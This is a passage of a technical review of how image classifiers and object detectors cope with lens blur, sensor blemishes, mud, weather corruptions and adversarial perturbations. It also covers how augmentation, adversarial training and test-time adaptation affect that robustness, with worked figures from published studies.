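| Coma | 0.06 | 53% |

So the rankings match only weakly, and hardly at all for coma. An engineer who chose between two models by their scores under simple blur would often pick the worse one for a particular lens. However, the comparison covers the 50 best models, whose scores are probably close together. Including the weakest models would probably make the rankings agree more.

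OpticsBench uses stronger blur than a camera normally produces. Müller and colleagues describe it as an upper limit for a whole image, although small objects such as distant pedestrians may be blurred that much. Across 13 selected models, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 42.7%.

Their other benchmark, LensCorruptions, is milder and closer to real equipment. From the published designs of 718 photographic lenses, Müller and colleagues chose 100 that cover the whole range of quality. They traced rays through each design to calculate how the lens blurs a point of light at five distances from the centre of the image. Twelve classifiers averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and 67.8% with lens blur. The average precision of eight object detectors fell from 47.0 to 38.6. The classifiers' accuracy correlated strongly with the sharpness of the lens (0.86).

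The accuracies in the paper also allow a rough comparison of the two benchmarks. In 53 of the 66 pairs among the 12 classifiers, the same model is more accurate on both benchmarks. But a large vision transformer came first on OpticsBench and sixth on LensCorruptions. Both benchmarks are based on real optics, and their rankings probably differ in part because one uses much stronger blur.

As the optics would suggest, accuracy was lower with blots from the edge of the lens. Classifiers lost 10.2 percentage points with blots from the centre and a further 7.4 towards the edge. The detectors' average precision was 40.9 with blots from the centre and 35.7 with those from near the edge. However, each test image has the same blur throughout, as if it were a small piece cut from a larger picture. AutoSens' *spatial recall index for the performance of machine learning algorithms* comes closer to one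 real camera by varying the blur across each driving image, and it maps where in the image a detector's performance changes.

These figures also depend on how finely the sensor samples the image. Müller and colleagues had to assume a pixel size for each lens, and with smaller pixels the same blur spot would cover more of them. Their lenses are photographic lenses in perfect condition, whereas production tolerances, heat and ageing can all make a car camera worse than its design. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* searches for the most harmful lens blur rather than testing how typical lenses perform.

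### Size, darkness and position

Dust can also settle on the image sensor inside the camera during manufacture. The cone of light has narrowed almost to a point there, so even a tiny particle can block most of the light for a few pixels. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, wanted to know how large and dark such a blemish can be before a manufacturer should reject the camera. They model the share of light it removes as

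$$f(x,y) = Q\cdot\exp\left(-\left(\frac{(x-x_0)^2}{2}+\frac{(y-y_0)^2}{2}\right)^{P}\right)$$

The blemish is centred at $(x_0,y_0)$, and $Q$ is the share of light lost there. $P$ controls how sharp the edge is. With $P=1$ the darkness fades outward in a bell shape, and with a very large $P$ the blemish becomes an evenly dark disc with a sharp edge. (The paper gives $P=0$ for the bell shape, but that would darken every pixel equally.) If $Q$ is 0.9, a pixel of brightness 200 at the centre drops to 20. Augustine and colleagues found no significant difference between the brightness values of a simulated blemish and a real one, but one example is weak support for the model.

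Researchers added blemishes to road images of 1,280 by 720 pixels and ran YOLOv5, a detector they had trained on clean images. In the harshest test, every object had a blemish on it. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide had no noticeable effect, and a 50-pixel blemish that removed at most 10% of the light lowered average precision by only about 0.1%. Blemishes that removed 90% of the light raised the share of missed objects by up to 12.8 percentage points. For cars, this would mean missing about 43% instead of about 30%.

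Blemishes on the lens affected nearby objects much less than distant ones. For the largest quarter of objects, even the widest and darkest blemishes changed the results by no more than about 1%. The smallest quarter cover at most 304 pixels each, and a blemish only 20 pixels wide covers about 314.

Blemishes at random positions did far less harm because most of them fell outside the objects. When the blemishes covered 1% of the image and removed 90% of the light, the share of missed objects rose by 0.4% to 1.2% across ten trials. The coverage figures may be slightly unreliable, since the paper's worked example for 0.01% describes 1% of the pixels.

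Mud can cover much more of the view. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) tested six detector families in six simulated traffic scenes, including a snowy road and a rainy street. It used 7,288 clean images and ten versions of each with increasing amounts of mud, from thin smears to opaque patches. The detectors had been trained on real photographs and received no further training.

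Mud reduced the performance of every model family. The smallest models did well on clean images but lost the most performance when mud was present. Medium-sized models were nearly as robust as the largest. The YOLO11 family was the most robust across nearly all amounts of mud.

Performance fell unevenly as the mud increased, with a marked dip in several families when it covered about 12% of the image. To explain the dip, the researchers measured how much of the mud lay near the centre:

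$$\text{CCI}=\frac{\sum D(x,y)\,w(x,y)}{\sum w(x,y)}, \qquad w(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The centre concentration index (CCI) gives more weight to mud near the centre of the image. $D$ is 1 for a muddy pixel and 0 for a clean one, $d$ is the pixel's distance from the centre, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Mud spread evenly over 12% of the image gives a CCI of about 0.12, and the same amount gathered in the middle gives a higher value. The CCI peaked at the amount of mud where performance dipped.

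The paper concludes that mud near the centre does more harm. This is plausible because the distant road is usually near the middle of a forward camera's image, and objects there appear small. Small objects were the most vulnerable in Augustine and colleagues' tests. But the evidence is one dip and one peak, and the simulator placed the mud at random. Moving the same patch of mud around the same images would be a much better test.

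Mud can land anywhere on a lens, but lens blur is usually strongest at the edges, where it may do less harm to a forward camera's perception.

Opacity is harder to compare. The mud study counts a pixel as muddy if its brightness differs from that of the clean image by more than a threshold, so a thin smear and an opaque patch can get the same score, and dark mud over an equally dark road may not count at all. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* also summarizes an earlier simulation that varied the amount and colour of blockage, in which the amount mattered most. Augustine and colleagues varied size and darkness separately, but their largest blemish covers only about 0.2% of the image, so their results can't be extended to a thin film of grease over a third of the lens, which would lower the contrast of many objects without completely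 hiding any.

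## Do natural corruptions do more harm than worst-case perturbations?

The answer depends on what "more harm" means. If we compare versions of the same change, such as ordinary snow and snow whose flakes someone has adjusted to fool a model, the worst case is by definition at least as harmful. If we compare different changes, such as thick fog and a faint optimized pattern, the natural corruption does more harm for some models and budgets but not for others. If we count failures over a year of use, natural corruptions plausibly do more harm in ordinary driving, but nobody has good figures for how often attacks happen.

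### Random and optimized versions of the same change

Let $S$ be a set of allowed changes to an image $x$, such as all the snow patterns that a program can draw, and let $r$ be the distribution from which the program or the weather picks one. Then for any model $f$,

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big(\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]\big)$$

because the minimum of a set of numbers can't exceed their average. If one snow pattern in a million causes an error, worst-case accuracy on that image is zero and average accuracy is almost 100%. The inequality gives no hint of how large the gap is for real models, so that has to be measured.

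Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark that makes this possible, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its snow attack draws flakes at random, then uses the model's gradients to adjust their intensity and direction. In the paper's example, the optimized snow is lighter than the random snow but misleads the classifier more. In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark, which now has eight main distortions. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent under random and optimized versions of each. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images.

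| Distortion | Random | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 0.1 |
| JPEG compression | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Pixelation | 74.1 | 0.3 |
| Elastic warping | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Glitch (shifted colour channels) | 55.8 | 0.4 |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 55.7 | 6.3 |
| Gabor (overlaid striped noise) | 47.7 | 0.9 |
| Kaleidoscope (overlaid polygons) | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 56.4 | 1.6 |

Random snow, compression and pixelation at these strengths lower the network's accuracy by a point or two at most, while the optimized versions reduce it to almost zero. Kaleidoscope ruins accuracy even without optimization, because it covers the picture with coloured shapes. Without Kaleidoscope, the average accuracy across the random versions would be about 64%.

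People can still recognize most of the optimized images. They picked the right label for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of clean images, though accuracy fell to 80.2% on the glitch distortion.

Harmful versions also seem to be rare within each set. When Kaufmann and colleagues searched a randomized grid with 1,000 trials per image, accuracy stayed at 74.1%, but a gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%. A thousand random snow patterns would therefore probably miss most of the harmful ones that an attacker with access to the model can find in 100 steps.

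Should an engineer care about a failure that rare? Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure between the average and the worst case. It counts an image as a failure only if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big] > \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a tolerance that the engineer chooses. Suppose that 3 out of 1,000 equally likely snow patterns make a model misread a stop sign. Average accuracy for that sign is 99.7% and worst-case accuracy is zero. With $\rho$ at 1%, the sign counts as correctly handled.

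Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events, since it treats those three patterns as if they were the only ones. This argument is good when the weather determines the pattern, but it fails when a person is looking for one of the three, because a tolerance of 1% leaves them all in place. The measure also depends on $r$. A uniform distribution over a program's settings is convenient, but real snow may not follow it.

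The worst case can matter even without an attacker if the corruption persists. A harmful lens blur can affect a camera's images for years, whereas snow changes from one frame to the next. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* therefore searches for the most harmful realistic lens blur. It describes a blur as a mixture of Zernike polynomials, standard shapes that correspond to aberrations such as defocus, astigmatism and coma, and uses gradient descent to adjust the amount of each one to make the model fail. Because the result is expressed as aberrations rather than pixel changes, a lens designer can see which faults to avoid.

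*Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies tolerances, the departures from a design that a manufacturer accepts. If one lens in 10,000 has a particularly bad blur, it hardly affects the average over all cars, but the car with that lens has the blur in every image.

### Different kinds of change

Thick fog and a faint optimized pattern belong to different perturbation sets, so the inequality doesn't apply to them. Published results on ResNet-50 show how easily the order of harm changes.

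An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 39% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Kaufmann and colleagues reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 0.0% by changing each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. For this network, a change that people would hardly notice does more harm than the average natural corruption.

They also tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 8. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C is 85.1, which is worse than the ordinary network's 76.7 and corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy. Under a strong attack with a budget of 2, its accuracy is 43.6%, so the attack does less harm than the corruptions. With a budget of 4, its accuracy is 33.8%, about the same as under the corruptions, and with a budget of 8 it is only 18.4%. Whether natural corruptions do more harm to this network than the attack therefore depends on the budget chosen for the attack.

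This network is often cited as a model that resists attacks but still fails on natural corruptions. Its accuracy on corrupted images is low, but much of the reason is that it scores only 54.5% even on clean images. Corruption lowers its accuracy by about 20 points, compared with about 37 for the ordinary network.

Some failures of adversarially trained models under natural corruption are specific to the type of corruption, as in Yin and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest contrast change, Ford and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 85.7% for an ordinary one.

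For large modern models, worst-case perturbations now do more harm than natural corruptions. DINOv3's results on ImageNet-C suggest that natural corruptions do fairly little harm to the best of these models. But when Kaufmann and colleagues attacked a large version of its predecessor, DINOv2, with a budget of only 2, their standard attack cut accuracy from 86.1% to 16.7%, and a stronger one cut it to 0.0%. So the claim that natural corruptions do more harm was reasonable for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but looks much weaker for a web-trained transformer, at least if the attacker has full access to the model.

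Results for optimized patches are also mixed. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a single patch harmed DeiT-small more than severe corruption of the whole image did, but it harmed ResNet-50 less.

The claim also covers unfamiliar objects. ImageNet-A was built by searching for pictures that a network gets wrong, so DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on it, which seems as bad as the result of an attack, is closer to a worst-case result than to an average one.

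Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, avoid the problem of unequal strengths by setting an attack and six natural changes, including noise, blur and occlusion, to each lower a ResNet-152's accuracy by 10 points. They did this on five datasets, then retrained the network on one kind of change and tested it on the others.

Adversarial training increased the accuracy loss from natural changes, in some cases doubling it. Training on natural changes reduced the accuracy loss under attack to 2 or 3 points on two datasets and removed it on the other three. Gulshad and colleagues note that an earlier study found no transfer in either direction, and they attribute the difference to having matched the strengths of the natural changes and the attacks. However, an attack that lowers accuracy by only 10 points is weak. The figures for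 ResNet-50 and DINOv2 come from attacks that reduce accuracy to zero, and training on blur and occlusion probably wouldn't help much against those.

### How often each change occurs

A change that nearly always causes a failure can still do little harm if it almost never happens. The expected number of failures is the number of times the change occurs multiplied by the fraction of those times the system fails.

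Suppose that a fleet of cars passes stop signs a million times in a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the car meets | Passes | Share of signs missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain or a dirty lens | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| A sign of unfamiliar appearance | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Optimized stickers | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The stickers are 45 times as dangerous as bad weather or dirt each time a car meets them, but bad weather and dirt cause 1,200 missed signs and the stickers cause 9. To do equal harm, the stickers would have to be more than 130 times as common as they are now.

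I think this is the most natural reading of the claim, and it is what people usually mean when they say, as Gulshad and colleagues do, that attacks are rare in practice.

However, a miss caused by an attack can do more harm than a natural one, because an attacker chooses when and where to act. Most missed stop signs don't lead to a crash, because nobody is coming. If one in 1,000 natural misses ends in a crash, the 1,200 natural misses cause 1.2 crashes. An attacker can pick a busy junction with a poor view. If one in five misses there ends in a crash, the 9 misses caused by attacks lead to 1.8 crashes. Drivers can also see fog and slow down, but they may pay no attention to a few stickers.

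Attackers also respond to success, so the rate of past attacks is a poor guide to the rate of future ones. Fog, by contrast, doesn't become more common when a car handles it badly. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers and change the method when the blockers catch up. An ad blocker may have to process optimized images every day.

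However, the 90% in the table is for a capable attacker, and most attackers can't read the internals of the model they want to fool. Distortions optimized for one model are much less effective on another. In a test by Kaufmann and colleagues, distortions computed for a ResNet-50 left a small vision transformer with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 69.2% under random versions. For a modern convolutional network, the figures were 67.7% and 74.7%. The optimized versions still did more harm, but by 7 to 9 points instead of 50 or more. This fits the trials on commercial cars, where sign attacks mostly failed.

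Whether natural corruptions do more harm than worst-case perturbations depends on the application. For a car on an ordinary road, fog and dirt probably cause more failures than attacks do, though this relies on a guess about how often attacks occur. It would be unwise to assume the same for an ad blocker or any other system that somebody profits from fooling.

### How errors in noise are related to nearby errors

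Ford and colleagues argue, mainly from a short calculation, that failures under random noise are connected to worst-case failures. The comparisons above all treat natural and worst-case failures as separate.

Treat an image as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Somewhere around it is the boundary beyond which the model gives a wrong answer. Assume that the boundary is flat and that its nearest point is at distance $d$ from the image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image in a random direction. Only the part of that movement that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy image is on the wrong side if that number is larger than $d$, so the error rate is

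$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23.

The number of coordinates, $n$, doesn't appear in this formula. It does affect the length of the noise, which is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

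| Kind of image | Coordinates | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single colour pixel | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32) | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet photograph (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

If a model misclassifies only 1% of very noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the nearest image it misclassifies is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Nearly all of the noise goes in directions that don't affect the model's answer, but an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. The attacker's change then needs a length of only 0.23. Spread evenly over the photograph, it would alter each value by about 0.15 on the usual scale of 255, which is less than one step of brightness and too small for anyone to see. The noise alters a typical value by about 25 steps.

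Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. On this account, small worst-case perturbations are about as common as one should expect from models that make some errors in noise, and explaining them doesn't require any strange property of neural networks.

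The flat boundary is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. In one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, fairly close to the estimate. But when any wrong label was allowed, an attack found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as "indri". More likely, the boundary curves, coming close to the photograph in a few directions and staying farther away in most others.

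The approximation failed in the opposite direction for an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations better than before but did no better in noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also departed somewhat from the line, because its nearest errors were farther away than its noise results would predict. Adversarial training can evidently move the nearest errors farther away without a proportionate reduction in errors in noise.

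A version of this result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a model's error rate on noisy copies of an image is $\mu$ (and below one half), then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. For any model with 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. To raise the median to 0.5, the error rate in noise would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million. The theorem only limits distances from noisy copies, though, and a clean image could be farther from an error.

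For noise, at least, the two kinds of harm are two measurements of the same errors. The error rate in noise measures how much of the space around an image the errors fill, and worst-case robustness measures the distance to the nearest one. A model with many errors in noise will usually have one very close to the image, so Ford and colleagues use accuracy in noise as a quick test of defences. Several published defences had seemed to stop attacks but had only made the gradients useless to the attacker, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

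The link is much weaker for other natural corruptions. Fog and low contrast move an image a long way in particular directions, and the calculation doesn't cover such changes. The evidence is mixed even for noise. Gulshad and colleagues found that most networks trained on other natural changes resisted a weak attack but did badly on images with Gaussian noise, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness were unrelated.

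### Optimized patches in noisy images

Both problems can occur in the same image, such as a grainy photo of a sign with stickers on it at dusk. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested this combination in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They took ten patches that other researchers had optimized against three older convolutional networks, put them on images from 100 ImageNet classes, and then added noise at severity 2, one of the milder levels.

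The table gives results, in percent, for five of their ten classifiers. The last two columns give the attack's success rate. For some models, this rate is much lower than the loss of accuracy, so it presumably counts only the answers that match the label each patch was made to produce.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | With patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and noise |
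|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 46.1 | 78.3 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Adding noise greatly lowers accuracy for every model. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise makes patches more effective, but the accuracy columns can't establish this because the experiment has no run with noise alone. ResNet-50, for example, lost 41 points, but it might have lost most of them without any patch.

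The success rates are better evidence. Noise alone should not push an image towards the particular label that a patch was made for, yet ResNet-50 predicted that label about four times as often once the images were noisy. This is probably because noise weakens the evidence for the correct class more than it weakens the patch, which has strong colours and edges.

The patches were made for three networks, including ResNet-18 but no transformers. The two transformers look much safer than the convolutional networks, but this result is mainly about patches made for other models. When Gu and colleagues optimized patches directly against transformers, the transformers did worse than the ResNets.

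Kumar and Agarwal also tested the patches on five object detectors. The patches alone lowered average precision by only 3 to 4 points (from 36.7 to 33.4 for YOLOv8, for example). Adding mild noise lowered it by another 13 to 18 points, to 15.9 for YOLOv8. The noise very likely did most of the damage because the patches had been optimized for a different model and task.

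## What makes models more robust, and does it carry over to new corruptions?

The most direct way to prepare a model for a corruption is to train it on images that have it. But dirt, weather and optics can damage an image in more ways than an engineer will anticipate. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur did badly on other kinds, apparently because they had memorized the training corruptions.

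### Training on noise

Adding Gaussian noise to training images can leave a network prepared for only one strength of noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its loss was lowest near that noise level and higher for both stronger and weaker noise.

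Random noise added to an image has an almost constant length. For a CIFAR-10 image at this noise level, the length is about 2.77, and more than 99% of noisy copies lie within 0.1 of that distance from the original. So the network trains only on a thin shell around each photograph, and its loss can stay high closer in, including on the clean photograph.

Leaving half of the images in each batch clean mostly solves this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half of them. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, the corresponding accuracies were 47.5%, 46.7% and 55.2%. In the loss comparison, the half-clean network was also trained on noise twice as strong, so the clean images may help partly by making stronger noise usable.

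These averages overstate the benefit of noise training, because three of the 15 test corruptions are noise. Training with noise on every image raised CIFAR-10 accuracy a lot on noise but lowered it on the weather and digital corruptions, which fits the trade-off between fine and coarse detail.

### AugMix step by step

AugMix tries to avoid memorization by making the training images vary as much as possible without destroying what they show. For each photograph, it does the following:

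1. It draws three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. It applies each chain to the original and averages the three results with random weights $w_i$.
3. It blends that average with the original, using another random weight $m$.

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

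Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, and the three chains change it to 120, 60 and 180. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 114. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 114, or about 106. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognizable, but the blending keeps the result close to the original.

AugMix makes two such versions of each photograph and adds a penalty to the loss when the network gives the three images different class probabilities. With $M$ as the average of the three sets of probabilities, the penalty is proportional to

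$$\text{JS} = \tfrac13\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\text{KL}[p_{\text{aug1}}\|M]+\text{KL}[p_{\text{aug2}}\|M]\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on all three images, the penalty is zero. If it gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in a choice between dog and cat, JS is about 0.07.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, with improvements on all 15 corruption types, including fog and contrast. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, the random chains alone cut error from 26.9% to 17.0%, almost two thirds of the total improvement. Adding the blending and the penalty brought it down to 11.2%.

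Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, brightness and contrast out of the training augmentations so that the test corruptions would be new to the network. Some overlap remains, because one augmentation reduces the number of colour levels, and Kireev and colleagues note that the resulting images look somewhat like heavily compressed ones.

### Corruptions outside the usual benchmark

Researchers have compared methods on ImageNet-C for years, so they may have come to favour those that suit its 15 corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this. It contains the ten corruptions, out of 30 new candidates, that differ most from those in ImageNet-C, as measured by a network's internal features. The paper concludes that gains from augmentation carry over to these corruptions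 inconsistently and usually poorly.

More recent figures from Yang and colleagues are less discouraging. The table gives ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the depth-aware corruptions of Kar and colleagues. Mixup blends two whole photographs and their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength. Suppress and Diversify, Yang and colleagues' own method, favours robust features early in training.

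| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Depth-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

AugMix's gain is about as large on the unfamiliar corruptions as on ImageNet-C, at four to five points. The original paper reported a gain of 12 points, probably partly because Hendrycks and colleagues trained their AugMix network for 180 passes through the data and started from a weaker baseline.

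The ranking of augmentation methods depends on the benchmark. TrivialAugment is the best single method on ImageNet-C, while Mixup is clearly the best on ImageNet-C-bar. One likely reason is that TrivialAugment's usual operations include changes in brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. Suppress and Diversify transfers least. Adding it to AugMix improves results on ImageNet-C by almost five points but makes them slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar. Kar and colleagues similarly found that combining AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method, helped much more on ImageNet-C than on their own corruptions.

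Gains on simulated corruptions can also shrink in real weather. Across six segmentation models, Suppress and Diversify raised the average score by 4.1 points on corrupted Cityscapes images, but by only 0.9 points on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night. The model with the largest gain on corrupted Cityscapes, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

### Augmentation that uses scene depth

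Kar and colleagues also use their depth-aware corruptions for training. To imitate a camera's focus, they split a scene into layers by distance, choose one part to keep in focus, blur each layer according to its distance from that part, and recombine the layers. The network therefore trains on images that are sharp in one place and blurred in another. They also simulate camera motion and new light sources. Applying depth-aware blur to 128 images takes 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform blur.

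They tested this on a transformer that estimates the orientation of surfaces. The table shows its errors. The last column gives the error on ordinary photographs as an angle, so its numbers aren't comparable with the others.

| Training | Standard corruptions | Depth-aware corruptions | Focus effects from After Effects | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
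| Standard corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Standard and depth-aware | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on standard corruptions helped only a little on the depth-aware ones, but adding depth-aware images helped on all three corrupted sets. The After Effects result shows that the benefit carries over to a different program, but not that it carries over to a new corruption, since both programs simulate a camera focused at the wrong distance. The small rise in error on ordinary photographs may be noise, because Kar and colleagues report that scores on that set vary a lot.

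### Adversarial training with a small budget

Several studies have found that adversarial training doesn't improve accuracy on natural corruptions, or lowers it. Kireev and colleagues argue that these studies trained networks with perturbations that were too large. On CIFAR-10-C, their network was about 74.5% accurate with ordinary training. Adversarial training with the usual maximum perturbation of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but a maximum of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. The larger perturbations reduce accuracy on clean images so much that the network does worse on corrupted ones too.

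The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the methods in their experiments. The first adversarial row uses a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the second uses a limit on the total length of the change.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
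| Adversarial, total limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| AugMix without the penalty | 95.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix with adversarial training inside the network | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget is a strong baseline on tiny images, but it adds less than one point on larger photographs. The variant in the last row, which also perturbs values inside the network, is more promising. It added 1.6 and 2.5 points to AugMix. Training it on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training and 1.3 for basic adversarial training.

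The result is surprising because the natural corruptions move an image about ten times as far as the training perturbations did. But the improvement didn't extend to fog and low contrast, which became harder under every method in this part of the study, including noise training. Kireev and colleagues searched over budgets for each dataset and chose the ones that worked best on the corruptions, which an engineer facing unknown corruptions couldn't do.

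The budget probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Gulshad and colleagues trained against a weak attack and natural changes still did more harm afterwards. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) reports that adversarial training with a budget of about 2 out of 255 raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs only from 33.6% to 34.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 70.3% to 61.3%. I expect adversarial training alone to help little on photographs of ordinary size.

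### Adapting during use

A model can also adjust to a corruption after it meets it. Recomputing the stored averages of batch normalization from the new images is the simplest way. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and make the model's answers more confident. They measure confidence by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Confident answers are right more often on average, so lowering the entropy can reduce errors even without labels.

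For each batch of images, Tent first recomputes the means and standard deviations. The network then multiplies every normalized value by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$, two numbers learned for each filter during training. After the network makes its predictions, Tent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the entropy, and the next batch uses the new values. The $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values make up less than 1% of the model, and Tent leaves all the filters unchanged.

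On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. Training on optimized noise, the best single robust training method in the comparison, reached 50.2%. Tent needs no advance list of corruptions, so it avoids the usual problem of transferring robustness to new ones. But it can't repair every shift. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers in street photographs, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a model's predictions more confident, which reinforces mistakes when most predictions are wrong.

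The images in each batch also matter. With a single image, the model can reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the class that already has the highest probability. Batches of mixed corruptions are also a problem, because one mean and one standard deviation can't suit them all.

On slowly changing video, updating the mean and standard deviation can also make a weak edge look like a strong one. In the earlier example, an edge filter had a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so a door's edge with an output of 18 became 2. On an empty highway in clear weather, the mean might be 4 and the standard deviation 1. A faint crack with an output of 6 would be −1 with the stored values but 2 with the new ones, the same as the door's edge. The update corrects for an uneventful scene as if it were a corruption. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images and used batches of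 64 or 128, so their results don't cover this case.

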